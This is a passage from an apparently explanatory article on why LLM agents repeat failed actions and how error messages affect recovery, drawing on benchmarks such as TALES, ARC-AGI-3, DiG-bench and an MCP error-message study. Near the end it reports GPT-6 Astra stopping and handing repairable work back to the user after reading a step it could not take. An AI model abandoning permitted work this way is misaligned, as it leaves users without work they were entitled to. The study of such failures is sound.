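| `pick up A blank paper` | 3 |
| Any command with `mix` | 0 |

The agent's 39 attempts used only four different commands. Between attempts, it read the recipe 13 times. On its eighth attempt, it fetched a wooden cup of red paint from the art studio, put it on a table and tried to move the paper to the cup, but got the same reply as before. Half of its 14 rollbacks returned it to the point just before it read the recipe. It ran out of steps with a third of the available reward.

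The agent had better reason to blame the name here than in the battery run, because it could see the paper in the room. The message may even have been accurate. But the agent tested its theory badly. It had already picked up the recipe by typing `recipe`, although the game displayed a much longer title, so it had evidence that a short name could work. The obvious equivalent was `paper`, the word that the recipe uses, but the agent did not try it in any of its 39 commands.

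According to *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, the agent misdiagnosed the problem when it searched for a name, and the missing step was `mix`. The log supports only part of this. It doesn't show why the game rejected the commands about the paper, and since the agent never used `mix`, it can't show whether mixing would have worked while the paper was still out of the cup. The agent still should have tried it, because the recipe named the operation and one attempt would have used only one of the 150 steps. Repeating the instruction would have added nothing, because the agent had already read it 13 times. As with the repeated washing of the towel, the agent failed to act on information it already had.

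The notes from this run were unhelpful in a different way from those about the cloth. One entry was that an item must be present and accessible before the agent can pick it up. A later one was that the item must also be in a specific state or location, and another was that the agent must use the correct name. These may all be true, but none gave the agent a new command to try, and it kept using the same four.

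None of the three runs clearly shows the remaining kind of failure, in which the agent does not notice that its action was rejected. The set-up makes this failure unlikely because a reviewer inspected the run both at intervals and on request, and received a count of the actions that had had no effect. An ordinary agent would have to recognize the rejection from the reply alone.

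## How often current models repeat failed actions

Measuring how often agents get stuck requires many ordinary runs. For *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran 76 model configurations on 122 text-game tasks, usually five times each, and released 47,022 trajectories. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as a limit on how much it may reason before acting. The benchmark's current version includes experiments from as late as October 2026.

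Every agent gets nearly the same short prompt, with instructions to aim for the highest score, reply with one short command at a time and try `help` when stuck. The prompt contains no rules or list of legal moves. A run normally ends after 100 steps.

The tasks come from five families of games. Jericho, the hardest, consists of 54 adventures, including the *Zork* series, that people wrote for human players.

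| Games | Tasks | Average steps in a known solution | Informative error messages | Points for partial progress | Accepts similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 13.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | No | No | No |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ALFWorld is the only one of the five without informative error messages. Cui and colleagues note that the original version of the game also had images, which made up for the missing detail.

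Comparing ALFWorld scores with the others can't isolate the effect of the error message, because ALFWorld also has the shortest solutions, gives no points for partial progress, and is the only family in which an agent can't make a game unwinnable. A "yes" in the table describes a game as a whole and may not apply to every reply. ScienceWorld has a "yes", although its message to the agent with the battery pointed to the wrong cause.

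### What counts as a repeated failure

Cui and colleagues wrote a program that searches the logs for what they call rule-learning failures. It makes two passes through each run:

- The first pass looks for an agent that gets an error message and keeps issuing the same command, although the game keeps answering with an error.
- The second pass looks for an agent that has settled into a word-for-word loop despite repeated feedback. The loop may consist of several commands.

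The second pass matters because a reply can be discouraging without being an error message. In *Zork*, Claude 3.5 Haiku typed `pray` for 36 steps, and each time the game replied, "If you pray enough, your prayers may be answered." Cui and colleagues point out that most reasonable players would have moved on much sooner. However, the reply does seem to encourage persistence.

Both passes compare commands exactly, so `pick up blank paper` and `pick up A blank paper` count as different attempts. This is deliberate, since changing the wording slightly is a sensible way to find a phrase that the game accepts. But exact matching misses an agent that holds a towel and tries to take a cloth, then a bar of soap, then a spray bottle, breaking the same rule each time. The detector therefore measures repetition, which is only one symptom of failing to infer a rule.

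A separate detector flags state-tracking failures, in which an agent tries to use something that isn't available. The program replays the run and checks each command against the true state of the game. The object may never have existed, may no longer exist, or may be in a room the agent has left. Typing `pick up battery` in the bedroom while the battery was in the workshop counts as a state-tracking failure, even though the agent treated the problem as one of syntax.

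Other researchers measure repetition differently. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation, which also leaves out the agent that tries one object after another. *TIDE* (2026) instead measures how much of a run an agent wastes. It treats any sequence of actions that returns the game to an earlier state as a cycle, including a single action that changes nothing, and counts a cycle as a loop when the agent immediately repeats it:

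loop ratio = actions spent repeating the previous cycle / all actions in the run

In the invented six-step towel run, the agent tried to take the cloth at step 3 and repeated the command at step 4. Only the second attempt counts as a loop, so the ratio is 1/6, or about 17%.

### Perfect scores on ALFWorld

Nine of the 76 configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, scored 100 on ALFWorld. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 88.3 at its medium reasoning setting, losing 7 of 60 runs (five runs of each of 12 games). It scored 70.0 when set to reason less and 81.7 when set to reason more.

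Twenty-six configurations scored zero on ALFWorld, including some that did reasonably well elsewhere. GPT-4o mini, for instance, scored 73.6 on TextWorldExpress, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 54.3. Generic error messages could explain this gap, because a weak model may never recover from a failure it can't diagnose. The scoring could also explain it, because ALFWorld gives no credit for a nearly finished task.

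A perfect score doesn't prove that an agent can infer hidden rules, either. An agent that goes straight to the right object and carries it to the right place never runs into the one-object carrying limit. But at least two of the 12 games ask for two objects of the same kind, and an agent would hit the limit if it tried to carry both at once. A model may also know the limit already, since ALFWorld has been public since 2020 and several papers include its rules in their prompts.

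### Failures per game

The ten highest-scoring configurations averaged between 4.4 and 9.5 failures per game, compared with a median of 32 across all 76. These figures combine rule-learning and state-tracking failures, so they don't show how many were repeated commands. The share of runs with at least one failure rose almost steadily down the ranking (Spearman's ρ = 0.87, where 1 would mean the two orders match exactly).

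Run length explains part of the difference. An agent that wins in six steps has few chances to repeat a failed action, while one that is stuck can keep failing until step 100. Phi-3-medium averaged 152.9 failures per game, which is more than the number of steps, so a single action must be able to count as more than one failure.

Jericho allows a fairer comparison, because even strong models nearly always use all 100 steps there. The ten leading configurations averaged 7.7 to 11.6 failures per game. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 7.1 and 8.2 in their first 100 steps. Strong models still have this problem, though much less than weak models do.

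The count is a poor predictor of any one model's success. Gemma 4 31B averaged 132.6 failures per game but won 60% of its ALFWorld runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 17.1 and won none. An agent can avoid repeating failed commands but still try many different useless ones.

### Loops in models that reason before acting

If agents repeat failed actions because they don't consider why those actions failed, models that write out their reasoning first should repeat them less often. On Jericho, Cui and colleagues compared five strong "thinking" configurations with five strong ones that answer directly.

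| Result on Jericho | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| Actions that draw an error about the command | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Runs that gain points in the last 25 actions | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| First-time actions that lead to a new state | 65.8% | 76.5% |
| Runs that contain an action cycle | 52.4% | 51.2% |

The thinking models did better on every measure, but only slightly on the last, with about half of the runs in each group containing a cycle of repeated actions. Cui and colleagues conclude that models often adapt to an error message immediately but don't reliably learn anything lasting from it. An agent may recognise that a command has failed but still not work out the rule behind the puzzle or abandon a bad plan.

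However, the figure for cycles counts a run once whether the agent repeated the loop twice or thirty times, so thinking might help agents leave loops sooner without changing the total. The two groups also consist mostly of different models, and the thinking models are generally newer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides a cleaner comparison because Cui and colleagues tested it with thinking on and off. Thinking reduced its average from 15.7 failures per game to 11.2, but its overall score hardly changed, from 52.1 to 52.5. The researchers also labelled the mistakes in seven difficult games by hand. The most common mistake was failing to learn from feedback, usually by repeating an action that had already failed in nearly the same situation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 5.4 such mistakes per game without thinking and 2.1 with it, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku made 25.3. These averages are rough because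 they come from one log per game for each setting, but they agree with the automatic count.

Some repetition may have little to do with reasoning about the cause of the error. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that when small models chose among four candidate actions, the probability of issuing a particular failing call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

### Whether more steps help

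Extra steps may help an agent that is still exploring, but they are wasted on one that keeps repeating itself. To test this, Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 steps on Jericho instead of 100. They compared each model's gain with its rate of rule-learning failures in the first 100 steps of the *other* games. The correlation was strongly negative (ρ = −0.82), so the models that repeated themselves most tended to gain least. The correlation with state-tracking failures was much weaker (ρ = −0.39).

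Losing track of an object therefore seems to do less lasting damage than ignoring feedback. But this comparison rests on only seven models, each of which played each game once, and the researchers also tried several other predictors. The best of these was whether an agent was still seeing new things late in a run (ρ = 0.93).

Longer runs can also give an agent more time to fail in the same way. When Cui and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps in *Zork I*, o3's score rose only from 13.3% to 20.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, began typing `quit` repeatedly after step 479.

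### Success from memory

The newest models in the benchmark improve much more with extra steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9 on Jericho after 100 steps and 66.9 after 500, while Claude Opus 5.5 went from 20.0 to 57.0. When *TALES* was first announced, no leading agent could reach 15% on these games.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from learning during the game. The Jericho games are old, and people have published complete solutions to them. An agent that remembers the solution rarely has to infer anything from an error message. On the first step of *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough".

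Memory alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, because earlier models had some of the same knowledge. According to Cui and colleagues, those models started on a remembered sequence but fell into loops after the first death or surprise. GPT-6 Astra recovers and continues. This is an improvement in handling failure, but returning to a known plan is different from discovering an unknown rule.

GPT-6 Astra's recall is also incomplete. The published walkthroughs score 95.8 within 500 steps, nearly 30 points more than the model. In 29 of the 54 games, none of the model's five runs reached the maximum score, although a walkthrough reaches it in 21 of those 29 games within the same number of steps.

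Cui and colleagues describe one run of GPT-6 Astra in a less documented game, *Break-In*, with the built-in hints switched off. The agent needed to get past a cockerel guarding a chicken coop. At step 177, it connected a red hat with the cockerel's red comb. It put the hat on at step 217, and at step 231 the cockerel looked at the agent's head and let it in. The agent had apparently worked out an unstated precondition. However, this is a single run, and the clue came from the meaning of the objects, so it doesn't show how the model would cope with "Nothing happens." The researchers recommend testing agents on newly written games, which no model can have seen.

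### Prompts that give the rules away

A model can also get the rules from its prompt. Cui and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the kinds of information that other benchmarks and training programs include.

| Information in the prompt | Used by | TextWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| None of the information below | TALES | 18% |
| Command forms | AgentBoard | 32% |
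| Command forms and rules of the game | BALROG, Intelligent Go-Explore | 28% |
| Actions that are possible at each step | verl-agent | 39% |

The rules state, for example, that an agent can cook meals only in the kitchen. Adding them to the command forms didn't raise the score further, but ten games are too few for a four-point gap to show much. The largest gain came from listing the possible actions, which saves the agent from working out what the game will accept.

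These results show that an agent's score can double without any change in its ability to learn from failure. They come from one small model in TextWorld, where error messages are already informative, so they don't measure the size of the effect for a leading model or for ALFWorld.

Listing the possible actions in a model's prompt may not help in every game when the model is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with such a list, and its success rose sharply on ALFWorld and TextWorldExpress. It did not improve similarly on TextWorld, and its performance on ScienceWorld fell. In TextWorld and ScienceWorld, the list can include harmless-looking moves that make the task impossible to finish.

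### Which preconditions agents violate

A count of repeated commands doesn't show which rules the agents were breaking. Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf*, built a household game that records this. Their game, AdventureGame, asks an agent to deliver three objects around a home, and it logs the reason for every failed action. Five of its categories correspond closely to ways of failing in ALFWorld:

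| Category in AdventureGame | Similar mistake in ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Inventory limit exceeded | Taking a cloth while holding a towel |
| Object has the wrong trait | Washing something that the game doesn't count as cleanable |
| Object is in the wrong state | Opening a cabinet that is already open |
| Object isn't accessible | Taking a cloth that is somewhere else |
| Object is already in the inventory | Taking a towel that the agent is holding |

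ALFWorld would reply "Nothing happens." to all five, while AdventureGame has a separate reply for each kind of failure.

In half of the experiments, the agent could carry only two objects, and the prompt included this limit. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o never exceeded it, but two Qwen2.5 models occasionally did, which can't be due to missing information.

The agents also had to learn for themselves that they could move only between connected rooms. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to go from the bedroom to the hallway, the game replied that it couldn't go there from its current location. The agent then took a valid route and followed the rule for the rest of the run. Weaker models made the same kind of mistake many times in one game. The reply didn't state the rule, but it showed that syntax wasn't the problem, and each room's description listed its exits. So the better models could generalise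 from a partly informative message. Jordan and colleagues didn't run the same game with a generic message, so their results can't show how much the wording helped.

Agents had more trouble correcting mistaken beliefs about objects. Those that treated two similar objects as the same thing, or imagined an object that wasn't there, often kept the mistake for the whole game despite observations that contradicted it.

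### Recovery outside games

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that browse the web and use office software. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. The errors range from clicking in the wrong field to misreading the task, so only some of them resemble a rejected action in a game.

The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%, without outside help. The rate ranged from 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on desktop tasks. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

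The study also gives evidence on whether agents learn from their mistakes. Duan and colleagues collected 613 pairs of errors in which an agent had recovered from the first error before making the second. The agent recovered from the second error in 56.8% of all pairs. The rate was 76.0% when both errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were of different types.

The researchers suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. That may be right, but the same pattern could appear without any learning, because some types of error are easier to fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all errors are of an easy type that agents fix 90% of the time, and half are of a hard type that they fix 20% of the time. An error that an agent has already fixed once has about an 82% chance (0.45/0.55) of being the easy type. The agent will therefore fix the next error of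 that type about 77% of the time, even if it remembers nothing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare first and later attempts at errors of equal difficulty.

In every same-type pair, an agent made a kind of error that it had already fixed. So even if the agents learned how to repair such errors, they did not learn how to avoid them.

When agents fail, they often have the evidence they need to correct their mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs back to the original fault. In 68 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. When agents did respond to a problem,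 they typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in a different form that a search for identical commands could easily miss.

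## Tests whose rules the model cannot have memorised

A model with a perfect score on ALFWorld may have known from training that it can carry only one object at a time, rather than inferring this rule from the replies it got during the run. Either way, it puts down the towel it is holding before it takes a cloth, so its actions don't show whether it recalled the rule or inferred it.

To separate inference from memory, researchers can write new games and keep most of them private. They can also put unexpected rules in a familiar setting. In one text game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't, so general knowledge about offices is a handicap. The best human players still beat the best agent on these games, which came out in October.

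Three other tests hide their rules and give no explanation when an action fails. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a set of visual puzzle games. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 games whose displays are short strings of text. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds that an agent explores freely before it gets a task.

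| | ARC-AGI-3 | DiG-bench | AutumnBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of what is hidden | What each key does and how to win | Lilies grow only on the graves of roses | How a simulated plant grows |
| What the agent sees after a failed action | The next picture | The next string of text and a list of legal actions | The grid, written out as colour names |
| Human baseline | People can solve every game | At least one person beat each game on a first attempt | A strong player (80th percentile) beat all five models |
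| Best model result | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 50 of 70 games, Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | Below the human baseline, models from 2025 |

An ARC-AGI-3 game changes only when the agent acts. If an action has no visible effect, the agent receives a picture identical to the last one, which is about as informative as the message "Nothing happens."

### ARC-AGI-3: from below 1% to 100% in eight months

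An ARC-AGI-3 agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The foundation publishes only a four-character code for each game, because a descriptive name could give away the rules. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that learn unknown environments, reports 25 public games, 55 that only the organisers run, and 55 reserved for a competition.

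The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people playing for the first time. The penalty is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for a level. Repeating a failed action therefore lowers the score even if the agent eventually wins.

In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness, the program that connects a model to the game, which did not keep the model's reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and compressed long histories to fit the model's context window. With that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

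ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, shows the same effect in a newer model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserved its reasoning. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed the adapter.

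A large part of the apparent failure to infer rules probably came from agents losing rules they had already inferred. An agent that works out what a key does and then loses its reasoning has to work it out again.

The September result is also the strongest evidence that a current model can infer hidden rules without explanations. The model had no access to the games in advance, yet it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it writing down the games' mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track each game's state.

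A model cannot have memorised the solutions to private games, but it may have practised on similar puzzles. On the earlier ARC-AGI tests, the foundation found that Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle although the prompt did not include the colour code. The foundation suspects that models had trained on many similar tasks, whether by design or not. In terms of the earlier Bayesian example, such practice raises the prior probability of the right sort of rule. The agent still has to infer which rule applies, but it has fewer plausible rules to consider.

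The pictures were another source of difficulty. When Battleday and colleagues translated five of the public games into text, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level in about as many steps as people took.

### Giving a model the missing rules

In one DiG-bench game, the player has learned that activating the letter `n` builds a bridge, but at level 3 the bridge is too short to cross the barrier, and the player gets no explanation. The player discovers by experimenting in a sandbox that standing on the symbol `~` makes the bridge three times as long, and then has to carry the `~` to the barrier and build from there.

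Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, while Qwen 3.6 27B, the weakest of the eight models that played the full set, won one. When Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules, without any advice on strategy, its wins rose from 18 to 69. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of the eight levels, up from two. It also almost stopped using the sandbox, which would make sense if it had been using the sandbox to look for rules.

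For this model, then, finding the rules was much harder than applying them. But the description also included the goal of each game, which an ALFWorld agent always knows, so the gain doesn't come only from learning what actions do. In *Learn2Play Bench*, by contrast, agents could learn rules from experience but had trouble turning them into good strategies. The two findings are compatible if some games need much more planning than others once the rules are known.

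The human baseline also required only one player to beat a game for it to count as solvable, and many of the players were puzzle enthusiasts. A typical person might well win fewer than 50 games.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee a high score on DiG-bench. Prime Agent, a system built on Claude Opus 5, reached 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but did no better than Opus 5 alone on DiG-bench's two hardest tiers. The runs ended on August 11 and did not include GPT-6 Astra.

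### When a complete description of the state helps

Agents can also fail because of rules they already know. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) placed 15 models in text simulations of laboratories, offices and other settings. The rules are ordinary ones, such as needing two agents to lift a very heavy object or a cloth to remove a stain, but the instruction doesn't mention them. The agent has to check whether an action is feasible, work out what is missing and then carry out the task.

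The ten leading models completed 85% to 97% of direct commands, such as putting a named cup on a named table. They completed only 32% to 53% of tasks that could require using a tool, checking each agent's abilities, and working as a team all at once.

In one task, a model controlled two agents that could each carry 9 kg, and had to move a 100 kg machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had them lift it together without trying a solo lift first. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, failed even with an informative error message. It sent one agent, received a message stating both the weight and the limit, and repeated the same command at the next step. It never tried a joint lift, although its prompt explained how to do one.

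Normally the agents had to explore to find out what was in each room. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave them a complete description of the environment from the start. The largest changes, in both directions, came from Qwen2.5-72B:

| Type of task | Agent explores | Complete description | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a tool that the instruction doesn't mention | 56.4% | 84.0% | +27.6 |
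| Needs a second agent, but the instruction doesn't say so | 65.4% | 42.5% | −22.9 |

The direction was the same at every model size they tested. They attribute this to the two types of task having different bottlenecks. An agent facing a stain needs to know where the cloth is, which the description includes, whereas an agent facing a heavy machine needs to compare one weight with one limit. The average scene has about 43 objects in four or five rooms, so a complete description lists those two numbers among dozens of irrelevant properties.

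That is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The complete description also makes the prompt longer, which might hurt performance whatever the extra text contains. Adding the same amount of unrelated text would help separate the two explanations.

A complete description would help the agent with the towel even less, because it lacks a rule, not a fact about the room.

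Training on successful runs had a similarly uneven effect. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0.6% to 76.3% on direct commands, but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on tasks where the model had to work out for itself that it needed a second agent.

### Tests that can only confirm a guess

An agent inferring a rule must also choose what to try next. Psychologists have studied this choice since 1960, when Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and said the sequence followed a hidden rule. People could propose other sequences, and Wason told them only whether each one fit the rule. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

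Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12. The answer is yes, as it would be for any other sequence that fits the guess, because all of them also fit the real rule. To discover the mistake, the person has to try a sequence that does not fit the guess, such as 1-2-3.

If the agent's guess covers only some of the cases that the real rule covers, testing a case that fits the guess can't expose the error. If the guess covers all of those cases and others too, only testing a case that fits the guess can expose it. So a test that the agent expects to confirm its guess isn't always a bad one, as *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) points out.

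An agent that attributes its failure to the towel rather than to its full hand is in the same position, because every further attempt while holding the towel will fail, as it predicts.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 model configurations number puzzles like Wason's, with up to 45 turns each. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it made only 0.66 tests that contradicted its current guess for every test that agreed with it. In Wason's study, the same ratio averaged 1.79 for people whose first answer was correct and 0.24 for those whose first answer was wrong.

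Models that ran more tests contradicting their guesses, relative to tests agreeing with them, tended to succeed more often. But turning on thinking raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while lowering this ratio from 0.50 to 0.14. The model must have improved in some other way, perhaps by coming up with better rules.

A prompt can directly change which tests a model chooses. Jhaveri and colleagues told models either to try a sequence with the opposite of some property of the last one, or to look for two rules at once, one for sequences that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six configurations with thinking, these prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Without thinking, the prompt to try opposites raised it from 19% to 25%, but the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%.

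Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words. A model might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the rule is "animals". Across 12 models, those that mostly ran tests they expected to confirm their guess succeeded less often (Spearman's ρ = −0.78). The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games, and only 27% of its tests were of this kind.

Good tests weren't enough, however, because an agent can disprove one wrong guess after another and still never think of the right one. GPT-OSS-20B ran the highest share of tests that could disprove its current guess, 59%, but did not have the highest success rate. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter.

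In AutumnBench, agents chose experiments without having to state a guess. They could reset the world at any time, which let them repeat a sequence of actions and change one thing. People used resets in every environment, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43. People also repeated much more of their previous actions after a reset, with an average overlap of 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people were testing hypotheses, but note that the pattern alone can't establish this. They also found that models often kept using a rule after recognising that new observations contradicted it.

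All of these results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra. Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it wastes few tests, but they don't show whether it chose its actions to distinguish between competing explanations.

### New rules and informative messages together

None of these studies varies both the novelty of the rule and the detail of the message. ALFWorld and *GroundAct* both use familiar rules, but ALFWorld returns a generic message and *GroundAct* returns informative ones. ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench use new rules and give no explanations. The tests differ in so many other ways that comparing their scores can't show how the message affects performance.

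A suitable experiment would need four versions of the same game. Two would keep ALFWorld's one-object rule. The other two would replace it with an invented one, for example that the agent can't take anything while a drawer is open. In each pair, one version would answer a failed pickup with "Nothing happens." and the other would give the reason. The quantity of interest is how much more the explanation helps when the rule is new:

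(new rule, explained − new rule, unexplained) − (familiar rule, explained − familiar rule, unexplained)

*ADAPT* (2026) already does something similar with another variable. Its household tasks vary whether an action's preconditions hold while keeping the instructions and structure the same.

An explanation might help a model more with an invented rule than with the one-object rule, because a model that already knows the rule needs only a reminder. But a model might also distrust an explanation that conflicts with common sense, much as AutumnBench's models held on to contradicted rules. In DiG-bench, wins rose from 18 to 69 with a complete set of new rules at the start, but a message that names one unmet precondition after a failure provides far less information.

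## Experiments that change the error message or its place in the conversation

Researchers can measure the effect of an error message by changing only the reply while keeping the task and the failed action the same. In an early comparison of this kind, Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, was gathering things for someone going out for a run. It was holding a cap, and the next step in its plan was to pick up an energy drink.

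*CAPE*, a 2024 robotics conference paper by Raman, Cohen and colleagues, describes a program that checked each planned step against a list of preconditions. When a check failed, the program added the reason to the plan ("I am already holding the cap.") and asked an OpenAI language model for a correct step. The model suggested putting the cap on the door. The program then reported that the robot wasn't near the door, and the model suggested walking there. This is the same problem as the towel example, except that ALFWorld doesn't explain why the action failed.

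Raman and colleagues compared this message with two vaguer ones on 100 tasks in the VirtualHome simulator and six tasks for the robot. They also tried adding three examples of errors with their corrections.

| What the model reads after a failure | VirtualHome: plans judged correct | Robot: plans judged correct | Robot: plans that can run in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Task Failed" | 41.1% | 18.3% | 75% |
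| The action that failed | 42.2% | 20.0% | 75% |
| The action and the unmet precondition | 42.6% | 31.7% | 100% |
| The same, with three examples | 47.0% | 45.0% | 100% |

In VirtualHome, most of the benefit came from reporting the failure at all, and adding the reason barely improved the plans. Without feedback, 73% of plans could run from start to finish, compared with 98% when the model read only "Task Failed". The reason mattered more on the robot, but that test had just 12 combinations of task and scene, and the people who judged the plans often disagreed with one another. The examples helped in both settings, so the model may have needed both the explanation and practice in using it.

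### Six messages for the same failed call

Xu and Wu (2026) made a much larger comparison with software tools in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools.) They replayed tasks from an existing benchmark up to a chosen tool call, replaced that call with one that failed, and saved the state. Five OpenAI models then continued from the same point with different error messages.

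Each of seven kinds of failure had 24 scenarios, for a total of 168. Each of five models tried every scenario three times with each of six messages, for a total of 15,120 trials (168 × 6 × 5 × 3). An agent could make up to eight more tool calls. It recovered if it left every service in the state that the correct calls would have produced.

These are the six messages for a ticket system when the agent is no longer logged in:

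| Type of message | Text |
|---|---|
| Generic | "Operation failed." |
| Cause alone | "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." |
| Wrong step that the agent can take | The cause, then "Call close_ticket first." |
| Step that the agent cannot take | The cause, then "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" |
| Correct step, wording 1 | The cause, then "Please re-authorize to continue." |
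| Correct step, wording 2 | The cause, then "Call ticket_login first." |

The average recovery rates for the five models were as follows.

| Kind of failure | Generic | Cause alone | Wrong step | Impossible step | Correct step, wording 1 | Correct step, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 81% | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Required field left out | 86% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 88% | 88% |
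| Call to the wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| Resource that doesn't exist | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Expired credentials | 61% | 82% | 81% | 45% | 84% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 66% | 8% | 6% | 88% |

### When the cause helps

In the first four rows, it made almost no difference which message the agent received, because even "Operation failed." was enough to make it look at its call again and see the fault. It might have sent "40 gallons" where the tool needed a number, or left out the name of a folder it wanted to create.

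When the credentials had expired, the call itself was correct. The agent had logged in earlier and had no sign that the login had lapsed. Stating the cause raised recovery from 61% to 82%. Once the agent knew the cause, the repair was easy to find, because it had a login tool and could reuse the credentials from earlier in the conversation.

In the missing-permission scenarios, the agent was still logged in, but the service rejected one tool until the agent logged in again. Stating that the agent lacked permission didn't help at all, and it gave the agent little reason to expect that logging in again would fix the problem. The message "Please re-authorize to continue." raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%.

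For rate limits, stating the cause lowered the recovery rate to 5%, from 59% with the generic message. The correct repair was to repeat the call, and the simulated service accepted an immediate second attempt. Agents often tried again after reading "Operation failed." but usually stopped after reading that they had reached a limit. A web program would normally treat such an error the same way, and the agents had no clock and no way to wait.

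This result depends heavily on the simulation. If the limit had lasted a minute, an immediate second attempt would have failed too, and the agents would have lost nothing by stopping. The drop from 59% to 5% is good evidence that the agents acted on the stated cause, but poor evidence that knowing the cause makes an agent worse at repairing failures in general.

### Steps that the agent cannot take

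On expired credentials, adding a terminal command to the cause cut recovery from 82% to 45%. The agents had no terminal, but they still had the login tool. (Xu and Wu took the command from their survey of deployed tools, where error messages often ask for steps like this.)

| Model | Cause alone | Cause and terminal command | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 |
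| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the GPT-6 models, almost always gave up. In 48 of its 68 failed trials, it left the repair to the user, for example by asking them to sign in. Xu and Wu call this literal compliance, meaning that the agent treats the suggested step as the only repair and stops because it can't perform that step. They cite OpenAI's own advice that Astra can take written limits too seriously and may hand work back early.

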